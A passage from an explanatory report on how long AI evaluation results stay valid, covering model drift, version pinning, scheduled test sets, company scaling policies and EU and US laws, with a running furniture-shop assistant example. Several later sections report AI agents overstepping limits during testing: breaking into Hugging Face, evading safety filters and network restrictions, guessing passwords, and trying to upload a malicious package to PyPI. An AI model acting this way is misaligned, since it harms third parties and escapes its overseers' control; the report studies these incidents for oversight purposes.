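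Iacono recommends deciding which claims need updating, and setting a review date or an event that triggers a new test. Despite its title, the paper doesn't estimate a half-life or offer a fixed expiry schedule. A model's age doesn't show how much a result has changed. A successor might score about the same on an easy test but program well enough to do a job its predecessor couldn't. Claims also go out of date at different rates. A new release can overturn a ranking of models in a day, while a finding about whether students trust AI may last for years.

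*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models tested in 18,574 papers were behind the best ones available at the time. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the test dates, because only 18.4% of the full papers gave one. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the gap was 3.52 points, so the 10.45-point figure may overstate how far behind the tested models were.

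### What changed behind the name

Repeated tests can show that an old result no longer holds, but they usually can't show why. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI replaced GPT-4.1's weights, added a filter or changed the software that runs it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic, including accidental routing errors, affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

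Asking the supplier doesn't always help. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and his co-authors contacted four companies about suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details.

The shop can't tell how much to retest without knowing the cause. If the supplier won't explain a lasting change, the shop should treat the model as new and repeat every test.

A stable score doesn't prove that nothing has changed, either. For example, a new filter that blocks only requests about weapons wouldn't change a model's reply to the letter "x".

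### Version pinning and notice periods

Version pinning means requesting a fixed, usually dated, version of a model instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to newer versions. The shop should do this wherever it can, because otherwise the supplier can upgrade the assistant without any release gate. Pinning doesn't prevent every change, though. Facchini reviewed the public documents of the five providers and Together AI, and judged Anthropic's promise to keep pinned models unchanged the firmest, but even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

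Suppliers can also redirect requests for a specific model name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but according to Facchini the responses don't show it. So besides logging the model name returned with each answer, the shop should have someone read the supplier's announcements.

Pinned versions eventually disappear, and the notice can be short:

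| Company | Stated minimum notice for standard models | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Not stated for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

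OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice their own policies specify. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason in this case. None of the public contracts commits the provider to keeping a particular model stable or announcing changes to it. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for example, is in its documentation, which it can edit, and not in its commercial terms. Facchini was the only person who coded these documents, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have private contracts with better terms.

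Three months' notice is probably enough for the shop to test a replacement, including its month-long canary, but two weeks isn't. The shop could ask for a longer notice period in its contract, though a small customer may not get one. It should therefore keep a second model partly tested, or make sure that staff can take over if the supplier retires the first. It also needs to check which model its previous version, version 14, uses, because it can't restore that version after the supplier has retired the model.

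### A small test set on a schedule

Between full tests, the shop could run a fixed set of 200 cases every week. Iacono suggests choosing the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as borderline decisions, known failures and safety-critical requests. For the shop, these might include a refund just over £100 and a request to see another customer's order. Nobody has tested how well such a small set predicts the result of a full test.

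The shop first needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, the same version gave a different answer to a repeated question 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. At those rates, between 6 and 14 of the 200 answers would differ from one week to the next by chance. The shop should compare individual answers as well as totals, and run the test at the same time each week to reduce the effect of daily and weekly patterns.

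Weekly tests also produce false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Repeating the test after each alarm, and acting only if the second run also fails, reduces this to about 12% if the two runs are independent. If the first result suggests a serious problem, such as a leaked address, the shop should switch to human approval while it waits for the second.

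The shop could use a cheap change detector to decide when to run the 200 cases early. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with the "x" test cost about 14 cents a year, but the test needs word probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter supplied them. The 2026 method needs only the model's replies and costs about 52 cents a year for an average endpoint in that study. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a service that checks endpoints every few hours and logs changes. Developers who already save their model's answers could use the statistical test in *You've Changed* (2025), which looks for changes in ordinary output text.

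A clean weekly run, like other monitoring, shouldn't postpone the expiry date of the original release test results, because a run of 200 cases will usually miss a rare failure.

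## What company policies and laws require

The furniture shop's supplier follows its own policy when it tests its model for severe misuse and, in some places, must also follow a law. Such policies and laws differ on what triggers a new evaluation, how old the evidence may be, whether the developer may release a model without it, and who decides.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a Centre for the Governance of AI blog post. The table compares two generations of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

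| Policy | What triggers a new evaluation | How old the evidence may be | Release without a new evaluation? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | About six months | Only if the model is not notably more capable than the last one fully assessed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
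| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A report falls due every three to six months; a significantly more capable model needs its own published analysis | Up to about seven months | Yes, unless the model is significantly more capable | The same two people, and sometimes the board and a trust |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a large jump in ability, or a significant change in how people can use a model | No fixed limit | Not for a new frontier model | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee |
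| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Regular testing, with alert thresholds | No fixed limit | Not once a model reaches a critical capability level | A corporate governance body |

### Effective compute and the first version of Anthropic's policy

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy called for new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months in any case. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods. If a developer doubles the computation and finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

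Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computation and efficiency both triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. Developers can count computation easily but have to estimate efficiency, usually by comparing how much computation the old and new methods need to reach the same score.

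The fourfold interval was meant to work with a sixfold safety buffer. Tests would trigger an alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. A model that just avoided the alarm could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be below the danger level.

In practice, Anthropic couldn't predict abilities that precisely. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions. One round of tests also finished three days past its three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.

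Version 2, released in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger, dropped the fixed buffer, and replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. This concern is reasonable, because a rushed test can miss what a model can do, and people will find the low score reassuring because it is recent.

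But by lengthening the interval, version 2 also doubled the time that some capability gains could go untested. A new harness can make a model much more capable without any new training, as GPT-6 Astra's two game scores showed. A trigger based on effective compute would miss this kind of change, so only the calendar trigger could catch it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of this scheme, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On paper, that made the policy a gate, but Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones.

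### Anthropic's move to periodic reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this scheme. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic describes the threats, the models' abilities and the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

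The reports are not tied to releases. When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis, which can be in the model's system card. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic decides which models qualify.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. One change allows a report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. A report published on 31 August could therefore describe the models as they were on 1 August. If the next report came out at the end of February, the latest full assessment available to the public would by then be almost seven months old. Some of its test results could be even older, because the policy doesn't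 set a maximum age for them.

Another change affects which earlier models Anthropic compares a new model with. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases model B and later model C, each slightly more capable than the one before. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would compare C with A. Under version 3.4, it compares C with every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, which can include B if B's system card covered them. Two modest improvements could then add up to a large one without triggering a separate analysis, at least until the next Risk Report, which has to cover every public model. Srivastava's register has a similar weakness with small patches.

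The policy also covers models that Anthropic uses internally, because a model can do damage inside a company long before customers can use it. If Anthropic decides that such a model could pose risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on reviewing models before internal use.

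Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, receive the report after it is approved. Their own approval is needed only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those its competitors already create. Srivastava's rules would require a more independent approver.

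Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers a limited role. Anthropic must commission a review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge the report's conclusions. The trust can also request one. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, but it doesn't have to wait for their comments before releasing a model. A separate outside review checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

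The definition of "highly capable" therefore matters, and Anthropic has already changed it twice. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause. The second test isn't met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if AI tools are making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been hard to turn into a workable test.

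The policy still includes some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That promise ends if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it hasn't yet matched them. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors have weaker safeguards, which may be the most likely situation.

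### OpenAI's framework and the changes after July 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also tied evaluations to effective compute, calling for new ones whenever it more than doubled. Version 2, published in April 2025, instead lists the situations that call for an evaluation. They include the planned release of a new frontier model, an AI agent that substantially extends what such systems can do, and an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

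OpenAI must also re-evaluate an existing model if a significant change in its use means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and adding significant new features. The rule could also cover a new memory system, even if the weights stay the same. But the framework sets no expiry date for evidence about an unchanged model.

The framework has two main levels of dangerous ability. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level it must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule the leadership. Like Anthropic's old policy, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

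A gate at public release can't prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, before OpenAI had decided to release the models involved. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would revise the framework to cover both training and deployment. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It also kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research projects remained paused until they met a tougher security standard.

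In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a further gate, which would require a developer to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases as a long-term aim and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. It was still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

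A safety case for training has an unusual expiry problem because training keeps changing the model after it is tested. A single approval at the start would therefore be weak evidence of safety for the rest of a long run. The developer would need to repeat some tests during training and decide beforehand which results would stop it.

By November, OpenAI had described a process in which a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from internal use to public release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model from the internet, because it can't yet rely on the model to behave well. The model's behaviour and the controls around it matter more as it gains access to real systems.

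This process starts much earlier than a release gate, but it relies heavily on OpenAI's judgement, since the company decides whether the combined protections are sufficient and its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision. Version 2 still appears to be the latest published Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI has described these newer practices mainly in its posts.

### Google DeepMind's framework

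In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions replaced these intervals with regular testing and alert thresholds. An alert means a model may be approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards.

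Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case that a corporate governance body finds adequate before public release. For advanced abilities in AI research, Google DeepMind extends these reviews to large-scale internal use. This release gate applies only to models that reach a critical level, so much depends on how often Google DeepMind tests its other models and whether the alerts come early enough.

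All three companies once used a multiple of effective compute as a trigger: fourfold at Anthropic, twofold at OpenAI and sixfold at Google DeepMind. All three have since dropped it, as the versions in the table show. The multiples were crude and missed changes in tools, but outsiders could at least argue about whether a model had passed one. A company's judgement that a model is "significantly more capable" is much harder to check.

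### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

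The Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, but most of the timing details are in a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by then, although it can sometimes get a short extension for the report.

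Under the code, a company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because further training or access to new tools may have changed what the model can do. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

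California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

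SB 53 mostly lets the largest developers decide what counts as a substantial modification, but their published safety frameworks must explain how they decide. They must review these frameworks at least once a year and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law, including its approach to new and substantially modified models. It is stricter about reporting serious safety incidents, with a general deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

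SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. A California developer can meet its reporting duty by publishing alarming test results on the day it releases the model. But California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework, so a promise to withhold a model could become enforceable if the developer includes it in that framework.

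It matters which document contains a promise. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risk assessment, model reports and updates separately from the Preparedness Framework. A company might therefore be able to weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document that regulators use to judge it. Anyone who wants to know what the company must do has to read both.

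These laws barely affect the furniture shop. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The shop's prompts and refund tool fall far below that threshold, even though the refund tool determines how much money the assistant can lose. The shop still has to decide for itself when to retest them.

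### Reviewing every release or reviewing on a schedule

In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) explains why fixed thresholds had become hard to use. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

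Anthropic's other main reason is competition. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky considers it an advantage that a Risk Report can't block a release, because its writers can be more candid. Similarly, Williams and Freund write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause.

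Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, objects that version 3 has no gate before deployment. He also thinks three to six months is a long time when new models come out every two months. He became less critical after learning that the reports supplement system cards and that a significantly more capable model needs its own analysis, but he still objects that Anthropic decides whether its own safety argument is strong enough.

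Williams and Freund were also negative at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that it still largely reports on itself. But they value the new information about internal models and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They suggest that Anthropic could require its board to approve any model above a certain level of ability.

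To test these arguments, suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on Monday and releases a new model on Tuesday.

Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't require a new analysis for a model that is only slightly better than the previous one. Version 2 might not have required a full assessment either, as long as the model was below the fourfold trigger and six months of improvements hadn't accumulated, so the two versions differ less in this case than the debate suggests. California would still require a published report if the model counted as new or substantially modified.

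If Tuesday's model were much more capable, version 2 of Anthropic's policy would have required the company to show that the model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds, or to put the required safeguards in place before release. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish an analysis when it releases the model. Even if that analysis concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic could still release the model if it thought the benefits justified doing so.

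The example shows that the dispute is about both how often a developer should test and whether a bad result should stop a release. These are separate questions, because a developer could test every release without ever letting the results stop one, or publish full reports twice a year and still refuse to release any model that failed a short test.

Anthropic's argument about slow studies is mostly about how often to test, and it is partly right. If a release gate required a months-long laboratory trial, the developer would have to hold the model until the trial finished or rely on a trial of an older model.

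But Anthropic makes this uncertainty easier to handle by keeping its stronger protections in place, including filters for dangerous content, without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. On Tuesday, the developer therefore urgently needs to know whether those protections work on the new model, which it can test much faster than it can run a laboratory trial. It can't rely on Monday's report for this, because a filter tuned on one model's outputs may miss dangerous answers from another.

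Anthropic could lose its lead if it paused releases for several months, but it probably wouldn't if it only ran a short round of tests before each release. The competition argument is therefore a reason to drop an unconditional promise to pause, but a much weaker reason to drop a required test. Williams and Freund add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

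Karnofsky's argument about candour is plausible. If the people writing Monday's report knew that one sentence could cancel Tuesday's launch, they would be under pressure to soften it. But nobody has measured this effect, and it didn't always occur under the old policy. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. Candour also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the people deciding on Tuesday's launch include those who approved Monday's report.

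Mowshowitz's complaint about timing is strongest when releases are frequent. If Anthropic released a new model every two months, about three could come out in a six-month interval, and each might be just below the level that requires a separate analysis. He is right about the central problem, which is that the policy doesn't set a result that a new model must achieve before release. But his claim that Anthropic can "just release things" goes too far, since the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments.

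The board approval that Williams and Freund suggest would help here. It would take little time and give the final decision to people who hadn't run the tests. The board would still depend on evidence from Anthropic's staff, so its approval would be a better safeguard if outside evaluators had also tested the model.

The best argument for periodic reviews is that a model is in use before its public release. Anthropic's staff may have worked with it for weeks, and it may have helped to write code or train other models. A gate at public release comes too late to prevent harm during that time, as happened at OpenAI with the Hugging Face breach. A periodic report can cover internal models, although it may describe problems only after they have happened. OpenAI's review before internal use addresses the risk more directly.

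A developer could reasonably use both approaches. Before each release, it could test the exact version and its safeguards, and hold the model back if it failed. The periodic report could later cover slow studies, internal use and the combined effect of many small improvements. The EU's code comes closest to this, with an assessment before release and regular updates afterwards.

The shop should check which models a report covers as well as its date. If the shop switched to Tuesday's model, Monday's report might be only a day old and still contain no tests of that model.

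## Risks that remain after a pass

When version 15 passes its gate, the furniture shop accepts whatever risk the tests didn't rule out. Srivastava calls this the residual risk and defines it as the risk that remains for one configuration, counting only tested safeguards. The person approving the release has to compare this risk with how much the organisation can tolerate, which is hard if nobody has written that limit down.

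### What a pass leaves open

Some failures are too rare for a test of practical size to find, as the shop's canary showed. A test can also lose its ability to rule out a risk as models get better at it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes a set of research tasks that once let Anthropic be confident that a model that failed them wouldn't speed up AI research much. Opus 5 beat the top human threshold on all but two, so the tasks can no longer show that a model is below the danger level. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was below that level, mainly because its staff had used the model at work and it didn't seem close to replacing them. This evidence is useful, but its error rate is unknown.

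Other risks are faults the developer has found and decided to accept. While Anthropic's staff were trying out Opus 5, it occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions to finish a task. An unfinished version that had lost its login to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored and judged that the behaviour didn't reflect significant risk. At a rate just under 0.01%, a million responses would still include nearly 100 such attempts.

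A developer may accept a fault in one model that would be unacceptable in a more capable one. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant risks at that model's level of ability, but warned that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. By July, it described a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, as its capability frontier. In the alignment risk section of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic relies heavily on the April update but doesn't say whether it had fixed the errors.

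A pass can also depend on a safeguard that doesn't work. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "low but still not negligible". It relied on several protections, including classifiers that block dangerous content in real time. Three weeks later, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. The company also revised its view of this risk for the worse.

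Adding a second safeguard helps less if the same problem can disable both. In one of Srivastava's examples, one control fails 10% of the time and another fails 20%. If the failures are unrelated, the controls fail together 2% of the time. If they share a cause, that figure could be as high as 10%. Srivastava therefore uses the range from 0% to 10% until somebody shows that the controls fail independently. For severe or irreversible harm, he counts a safeguard only after somebody has measured how well it works under realistic failure, and he expects an independent party to verify the result.

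Finally, a pass doesn't cover harms that nobody tested for. Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5, without expert testing or trials with human participants, because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. But Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Part of the evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger came from a protein-design exercise in which it delivered all 30 designs, while one run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 and another delivered none. Three runs are weak support for skipping the other tests, though Anthropic may well be right that Mythos 5 is stronger.

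A system can cause harm while working as intended, and a test for mistakes won't detect that harm. If the shop's returns policy is unfair to customers who were in hospital when the deadline passed, an assistant that applies the policy correctly will treat them unfairly.

### What to carry into the next release

To avoid silently treating residual risk as zero, Srivastava requires each entry to give either an upper bound or an explicit abstention, which means that the evidence is too thin to support a bound. In his invented refund agent example, an over-limit refund gets through in at most 6% of forced attempts, based on the 60 clean trials described earlier. He abstains on harm from the refund policy itself because there are no data on what happens to customers.

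The 6% bound applies to each forced attempt, not each conversation. If one in 1,000 of the shop's 40,000 monthly conversations included such an attempt, the bound would allow an average of 2.4 over-limit refunds a month. If fraudsters shared a trick and attempts rose tenfold, the bound would allow 24, even though nobody had changed the assistant. The shop should therefore record how many attempts it assumed.

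Under the same rule, the shop can't count insurance as a reduction in harm, because insurance may repay the shop after a fraudulent refund but doesn't stop the refund. Management's decision to accept a risk doesn't reduce the risk either.

Exceptions to Srivastava's rules need a reason, an approver and an expiry date. Granting an exception for an unproven claim doesn't add evidence, so the claim remains unproven.

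Combining this rule with the fields in Srivastava's evidence register gives the shop a record it can carry from version 15 to version 16:

| Risk | Upper bound | Safeguard relied on | Owner | Expires after | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund over the limit | 6% of forced attempts | Refund limit on the server | Payments engineer | 60 days | The model or refund service changes, or attempts exceed 40 a month |
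| Another customer's address revealed | 0.18% of conversations, if reviewers catch every leak | Order system refuses requests for other customers' orders | Head of customer service | 90 days | Anyone confirms a leak, or the assistant gains memory |
| Returns policy unfair to some customers | None known | None | Head of customer service | 90 days | The policy changes, or complaints show a pattern |

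The 0.18% bound comes from a canary release in which none of the 2,000 conversations contained a leak. The entry for the returns policy lists no bound or safeguard, but it is more useful than a blank, which the next team could take to mean there is no risk.

If version 16 uses a substantially new model, the team should replace the 6% with "none known" until it has repeated the forced attempts.

### How accepted losses add up

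Suppose the shop compares each new version with the previous one and allows its score on following the returns policy to drop by up to 0.02. If version 14 scored 0.95, version 24 could score 0.75 even though all ten releases after version 14 met the rule.

Under Lonkar's rule, a version that was truly 0.02 worse would rarely pass, because the lower confidence bound has to stay within the margin. But a version that was 0.01 worse could pass regularly if the test were large enough, and ten such releases would add up to a drop of 0.10.

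Lonkar's fixed baseline for protected measures prevents this build-up. If version 14 remained the baseline, version 24 could be at most 0.02 worse than version 14.

To change the baseline, the shop must run a bridge test, which compares the proposed baseline with the old one on fresh cases. It sets the largest acceptable loss, ρ, before the test. After K changes of baseline, the current version's total loss against the first baseline is at most

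ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

where ε is the margin for the current version against the latest baseline. If the shop changed its baseline ten times and allowed 0.02 each time, the baselines could lose 0.20 between them, and the current version could lose another 0.02. With only two changes, the limit would be 0.06. The proof assumes that every comparison uses the same measure and the same mix of cases. If the shop began selling abroad halfway through and changed its test questions to match, it could no longer simply add the losses.

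The shop could instead choose a total first, such as 0.05, and divide it among ten changes of baseline, allowing 0.005 for each. Measuring a difference to within 0.005 takes 16 times as many cases as measuring it to within 0.02.

Bridge tests also use up the same overall allowance for error as tests of new versions, so each one means later tests need more cases. In Lonkar's planning example, the tenth test in the series needs nearly twice as many cases as the first.

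Keeping a fixed baseline has other costs:

- **The old version must keep running.** It has to answer the new test cases, so its saved answers aren't enough. The shop can't do this once its supplier has retired the model.
- **The baseline can become obsolete.** If the shop changes its returns policy, version 14 will give wrong answers, and matching it will prove little.
- **Later improvements have no protection.** If version 18 is 0.05 better than version 14, version 19 could be 0.07 worse than version 18 and still pass.

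As a reasonable compromise, the shop could keep one baseline until close to its retirement date, run a bridge test while both versions are available, and record how much of the total allowance remains. It could also compare each candidate with the incumbent to protect later improvements, although this requires more tests.

Separate risks add up too. If the shop accepts ten risks, each with an expected loss of up to £200 a month, it has accepted a total expected loss of up to £2,000 a month. Srivastava notes that expected losses can be added even if the risks are related, as long as nobody counts the same loss twice. The approver should see the total, because each entry may look too small to worry about.

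### How Anthropic describes leftover risk

Anthropic describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in words:

| Date | Models | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
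| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The first rating comes from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which was practice for later reports.

Anthropic's case for Opus 5 in July rested mostly on comparisons with other models. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and its alignment seemed no worse. It was better at acting without detection than some recent models, but worse than Mythos Preview. It got around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5.

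Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says in the September card that the incidents, which happened during cybersecurity evaluations, had made it less certain about the risk.

Anthropic investigated those incidents and found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic was most worried about a case in which Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

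The PyPI incident undermines the part of the case for Opus 5 that relied on its similarity to Mythos 5. That similarity was reassuring in July only if Mythos 5's behaviour was acceptable, and after the incident it became a reason for concern. If a risk record relies on a comparison with another model, developers should therefore reopen it when they learn of problems with that model.

The word "low" is also hard to use in a gate. The Opus 5 card gives no number for its alignment rating, so under Srivastava's rule the rating provides neither a bound nor an abstention. Even Anthropic mixed up "low" and "very low" in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it corrected in June to match the "very low" rating inside.

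A broad risk label can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that alignment methods are improving more slowly than abilities, so the risk keeps rising while the rating stays at "very low". He adds that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. Anthropic did provide one fixed point of comparison by stating that the risk was higher than before Mythos Preview. But without numbers, nobody can tell how much each new model raised the risk within the "very low" range.

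### What outsiders have checked

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the October 2025 report, and Anthropic published the review alongside it. METR later examined part of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some unpublished material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. That is a judgment of Anthropic's argument and doesn't mean that the risk was high.

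Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself, though the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking skills and aspects of its alignment. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic made an eight-week agreement with METR that the two can extend. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports, which gives Anthropic less freedom to pick a friendly reviewer.

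### Whether recording a risk makes it easier to ignore

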